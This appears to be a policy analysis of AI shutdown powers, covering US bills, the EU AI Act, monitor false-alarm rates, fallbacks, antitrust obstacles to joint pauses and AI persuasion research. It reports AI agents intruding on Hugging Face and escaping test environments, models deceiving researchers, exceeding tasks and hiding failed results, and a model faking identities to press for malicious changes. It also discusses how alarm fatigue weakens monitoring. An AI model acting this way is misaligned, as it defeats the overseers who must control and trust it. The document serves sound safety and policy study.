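| 27 June, when on-call staff received an alert | 12 July | Agents had begun taking confidential information from Hugging Face the day before |
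| 19 July, when monitoring raised another alert | 3 August | OpenAI had already shut down the last known copy |

Only the earliest of these reports would have given officials much chance to prevent the break-in. Making that report would have required a team inside OpenAI to recognise the agents' messages as a legal matter while the company's leaders did not know about them.

OpenAI said the model that drove the intrusion was an internal one it had never put on the market. The bill probably still covers such a model if its developer qualifies through other products, because the shutdown rule applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity". But the revenue test refers to income from "such technology", so a company could argue that the duties apply only to models it sells. The bill would not cover a laboratory that built an extremely capable model but sold nothing.

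The department could close that gap when it updates the definition of a covered company. It cannot redefine a covered incident, so only Congress could change the exclusion for testing.

### Stalled in Congress

The House bill was still in committee on 2 September, according to The Next Web. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

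On 16 September, Rand Paul blocked a different Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could cause more delay.

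Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a day on the Senate floor. Any senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so Paul's objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. Kennedy's own assessment is more informative. He said there was "no appetite" among Republican senators to do anything about AI, as WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported.

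Later efforts also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that another objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

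Public opinion doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. People can support that general idea and still disagree about who should control shutdowns, so the poll doesn't show support for every part of the bill.

### Europe and Britain

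Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, according to The Next Web. Congress is still debating such a power. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission use its power where "necessary and appropriate", so it does not have to wait for an incident. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

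This is better than the American bill on timing, but its reach is narrower. A model withdrawn from the EU market could still run in the United States, and its developer could still use it internally. The AI Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but it is unclear whether that duty applied to the July break-in, because OpenAI described the main model as internal. The Next Web noted that the AI Office publishes nothing about its use of these powers, so outsiders could not tell whether it had used them.

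The EU's power covers models on the market, and the American bill covers only companies that sell access to their models. This leaves an important gap, because METR's study suggests that a rogue deployment could plausibly begin inside an AI company. A law could instead apply to any model above a certain training cost from the moment its developer starts using it, even if no one outside the company has access.

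The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, about eleven weeks before Burnham proposed "control at every level". The headline of Hale's (2026) report on the decision, *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*, quotes the argument that superintelligences created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

The US Commerce Department could withdraw two models worldwide in June because their developer was American. A British order to an American company would be much harder to enforce outside Britain, but a national power could still be useful. Britain could order a stop in data centres on its own territory, or require British companies to stop using a dangerous model. It could also have a procedure ready for quickly passing evidence to the American authorities, who might be able to stop the model at its source.

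### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. Existing powers and current proposals differ widely on these questions.

Anthropic's proposal gives courts the largest role. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording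 was "not precise enough" and would change.

| Power | Who decides | What must happen first | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's order of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | No published test | Courts, if somebody sues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | A covered incident | The same secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Whatever the company considers sufficient | The company controls its own switch |
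| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission finds the measure necessary and appropriate | EU courts |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | The court decides before the block |

Leaving the shutdown decision to the company is probably the fastest option when the company notices a problem and wants to act, because its staff know where the model is running and what depends on it. But this approach helps little when the company refuses to shut the model down, or when several companies have to stop at once.

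Requiring a court's approval first would best protect against a repeat of June. The government would have had to present its evidence of the jailbreak, and Anthropic could have answered it. But people may not notice when a system becomes able to resist shutdown, so by the time the government can prove to a court that a risk is imminent, it may already be hard to stop. METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models even after reading the company's internal risk report, and a judge with a few days to decide would face the same uncertainty.

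The evidence required for a shutdown order should depend on how long the shutdown will last. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a shutdown would certainly prevent it, and each week offline costs $1 billion. A one-week shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, while a 50-week shutdown needs a chance above 5%. A government could reasonably order a shutdown of a few days on thin evidence and need much stronger evidence to extend it.

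The AI Kill Switch Act lets a shutdown order take effect before any review but does not guarantee a prompt court ruling afterward. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to respond, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, and the order does not expire. A company with a strong case could therefore wait a week for the secretary's answer and much longer for a court ruling.

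Congress could fix this by making each order lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extends it. Temporary restraining orders that American courts issue without hearing the other side work similarly, and normally last no more than 14 days. Under a seven-day limit, the June order would have ended on 19 June, 11 days before the government lifted it, unless Commerce had persuaded a court to extend it. The government could still have stopped both models on the first evening.

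Any such court would need evidence from someone other than the government and the company. In June the two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak let Fable 5 do anything that other public models could not. Independent evaluators with access to the models could have tested this. Amodei's proposal relied on outside assessment, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not require it before or after an order.

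Evaluators would also need a legal right to the information, because companies can now limit what evaluators see and publish. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of a jailbreak would help people use it. The bill goes further and exempts from public-records requests all non-public information that companies submit. The secretary would have to report each order, and the finding that prompted it, to Congress, and could publish the report without the dangerous details. Other developers would then know what kind of evidence leads to a shutdown and could check their own models for the same problem.

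## Whether people would use the power in time

A company can have a working shutdown mechanism and clear authority to use it, and still leave a dangerous system running because nobody decides to stop it. OpenAI's on-call staff came close to this on 27 June, when they let a test continue after an alert. Deciding to stop is harder when most alarms are false, customers depend on the model, or rivals would carry on.

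### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose a company monitors a million agent runs a day, of which one is dangerous. Its monitor always catches the dangerous run and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others. Even with a monitor this accurate, staff would get about 100 false alarms for each real one.

| Share of harmless runs flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
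| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

If a dangerous run came once a year instead of once a day, the same monitor would raise about 36,500 false alarms for each real one.

Checking 100 alarms a day for half an hour each takes 50 hours. Staff who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time. They hear immediately from colleagues whose work they interrupt, but an alarm they wrongly dismiss may have no visible effect for weeks. Even conscientious staff are therefore likely to check less carefully over time, or to ask for a less sensitive monitor, which would miss more of the dangerous runs.

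A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms, only one false alarm a day would reach staff, and about half of the alarms they saw would be real. But the same innocent activity may set off both checks. For example, a legitimate test of hacking skills looks much like hacking.

### Small stops and fixed rules

Staff can act on weak evidence if the action is cheap. When an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, a stop is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than 100 times its cost. If pausing one run for half an hour costs $50, the pause is worthwhile to prevent any harm above $5,000. Withdrawing a product that earns $100 million a day would be worthwhile only to prevent a harm above $10 billion for each day offline. A company can therefore pause single runs readily and take larger steps as the evidence gets stronger.

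OpenAI reviewed its paused work in a similar way after the July incident. It had halted all runs of its most advanced models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided separately whether each remaining piece of work could resume. It gave priority to safety and alignment research. A broad stop interrupts that research too, which gives even safety-minded staff a reason to hesitate.

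Pausing runs one at a time does little against a group like the 1,200 or so agents that shared a message board in July. A company could instead stop a whole group when several alarms come from it. Suppose the million daily runs fall into groups of 1,000, and three alarms stop a group. If false alarms were independent, this rule would stop about one harmless group a week. The real figure would be higher, because agents doing the same legitimate task tend to set off the same false alarm.

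Rules fixed in advance let people weigh the costs before they are tired or under pressure to launch a product. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for instance, makes continuing doubt a reason to pause. But someone must still judge whether an alarm falls under the rule, and the company can change the rule. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI's updated safety framework said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That exception could weaken a rule just when competition is strongest. Lehane has since promised that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but OpenAI would decide when it had reached that point.

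Independent evaluators working inside the company could make such promises harder to abandon. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). These are independent staff with employee-like access who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the company had begun working with some by November. Evaluators could help even without the power to stop a model, because executives may find it harder to ignore an alarm that an outsider has also seen.

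### When stopping does too much harm

A hospital might start by using a model to schedule appointments, then use it to decide which patients to see first, and later to check prescriptions. Each added use makes a sudden shutdown more dangerous for patients. *Can't we just unplug it?* compares such systems to companies that are "too big to fail", whose failure would do too much damage elsewhere. The people who would suffer that damage have a reason to oppose a shutdown, which makes it harder to say who the "we" in the essay's title are.

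The more people depend on a model, the stronger the evidence they need to justify shutting it down, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier illustration, a one-week shutdown costing $1 billion was worthwhile if the chance of a $1 trillion disaster was above 0.1%. If businesses and governments came to rely on the model so heavily that each week offline cost $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 2%. Officials might then wait for evidence that arrives only after the system is beyond their control, and people would in practice have lost the power to stop it without any resistance from the system.

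According to the essay, emotional dependence is likely to create pressure against shutdown, perhaps as much as economic dependence. People who regard a model as a friend or partner may object to stopping it, and so may people who worry about its welfare.

AI companies are also becoming dependent on AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a company suspected a model that also did its security monitoring, shutting that model down would end the monitoring too. Using a separately trained model for monitoring would avoid this.

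A *fallback* is another way to do the work while a system is off. In July, TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a government-ordered shutdown could disrupt businesses unless they had a second model to switch to immediately. In October, McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) urged organisations to plan for a shutdown. This advice is not evidence that many have prepared. The June order did test how Anthropic's customers would cope with a shutdown, but the test was fairly easy because the company's other models stayed available.

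| Fallback | What it covers | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same developer | The withdrawal of one model | The whole family has the same flaw |
| A rival's model | The loss of one developer | Too many customers switch at once |
| An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines | The loss of every hosted model | It is not capable enough, or a wider halt covers it |
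| Simpler software or trained staff | A halt to all advanced AI | Staff are out of practice, or there are too few |

Switching to rivals gets harder when one model is very popular. If a model that did 40% of the world's AI work went offline and all its users moved elsewhere, the remaining models would have 67% more work. Rivals might not have enough spare chips, at least until cloud providers could reassign the stopped model's.

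An organisation can keep a fallback in working order by always sending it a small share of real work, say 5%. Fallbacks also make it easier for officials to order a stop. If fallbacks removed nine-tenths of the $20 billion weekly cost, a one-week shutdown would again be worthwhile at a 0.2% chance of disaster. Governments that want a usable shutdown power therefore have reason to require fallbacks in hospitals and other essential services, as well as stop controls at AI companies.

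### The cost of stopping alone

A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and fall behind technically. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that American AI developers were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing development.

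In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. Suppose two AI companies each value a joint pause at 3 and a continued race at 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company gains 1 by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up with 1 instead of 3.

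How much a company loses by stopping depends on how long it stops. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. By that measure, a company that stopped for two weeks would fall about 8% behind a rival that kept going, and one that stopped for a year would fall 88% behind. Competition is therefore a much better excuse for refusing a long pause than for refusing an emergency stop.

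Competition can also reward caution. Amodei argues that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of them. He has an interest in believing this. A practice that attracts staff is also easier to copy than one that takes a popular product offline.

### Whether companies may agree to stop together

Companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to pause together, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. These ordinarily include deals between competitors to limit output, and Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI policy, warns that a court might see a joint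 pause as such a deal.

The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Little | Rivals may continue |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Some, though easier to defend | One company's failed test still limits its rivals' output |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High | A company may secretly break it |
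| A law requires them all to pause | Very little | Congress has to pass it |

The terms that would make a pause hold, such as a duty to notify others and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed. A safety justification might not help, since the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but that a company's lawyers could still advise against risking years of litigation and triple damages.

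On 18 September, less than three months after Felstead's article, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Amodei had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Public statements of support seem fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit shows that even talking about a joint slowdown can get a company sued.

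Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting. Both could be right, because companies can strengthen their own safeguards without a waiver but may need one to agree on limits. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude.

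These antitrust claims do not prevent a company from stopping its own model. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not oppose companies asking the government for regulation. The legal obstacle matters most when several companies' models share a dangerous weakness. Even then, a government order to all of them would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

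### The model OpenAI held back

Ten days after the lawsuit, OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to launch in October, without any agreement with its rivals. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so shelving it probably had a real commercial cost.

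This is good evidence against the view that competition always stops companies from slowing down. OpenAI has accepted other delays too. Fortune reported in late September that the company was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public this year while it continued its safety work.

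But GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers who depended on it, and OpenAI had released three other models that month. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that the AI Security Institute found hiding failed results from reviewers, so it is hard to tell from outside what OpenAI requires of a model before releasing it. Withdrawing a model that people already use is harder, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June only after a government order.

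### Whether a model could talk people out of it

An AI system might also persuade its operators to leave it running. The best evidence on AI's persuasive ability is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. The study consisted of four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

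| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The effects on opinion mostly faded. When the team surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

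The study is weak evidence that an agent could persuade trained staff not to shut it down. The volunteers had little at stake and did not know whether they were talking to a machine, whereas on-call staff know that the agent may be dangerous and have training, colleagues and a rule to follow. Shifting someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is also much easier than getting that person to break a rule.

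The study is better evidence that staff should not let an agent try to persuade them. AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. People could hardly tell the accurate claims from the false ones. The typical conversation in the study took only 14 minutes, and a staff member with half an hour to decide whether an alarm is false could not check 37 claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. But it still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, so limiting the agent's messages is only a partial defence.

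A fixed rule protects staff only if the agent cannot supply the grounds for an exception. OpenAI's rule lets work continue when staff can show conclusively that an alarm is false, and an agent could offer them a convincing but false explanation. The company could require staff to pause the run before they consider anything the agent has written, which would delay an agent with a good explanation only a little. Staff would also have to be careful with summaries by other AI systems, which can adopt the agent's point of view, as Wijk and colleagues found.

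Executives and officials may be easier to persuade than on-call staff. They decide whether to keep a model offline for weeks, usually without a fixed rule, and may consult AI systems many times while deciding. Hackenburg and colleagues did not establish whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. A model could also apply pressure without revealing itself. The AI Security Institute has said Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities to press people to approve malicious changes to a piece of open-source software. An official who receives thousands of messages against a shutdown may need to find out how many came from real customers.
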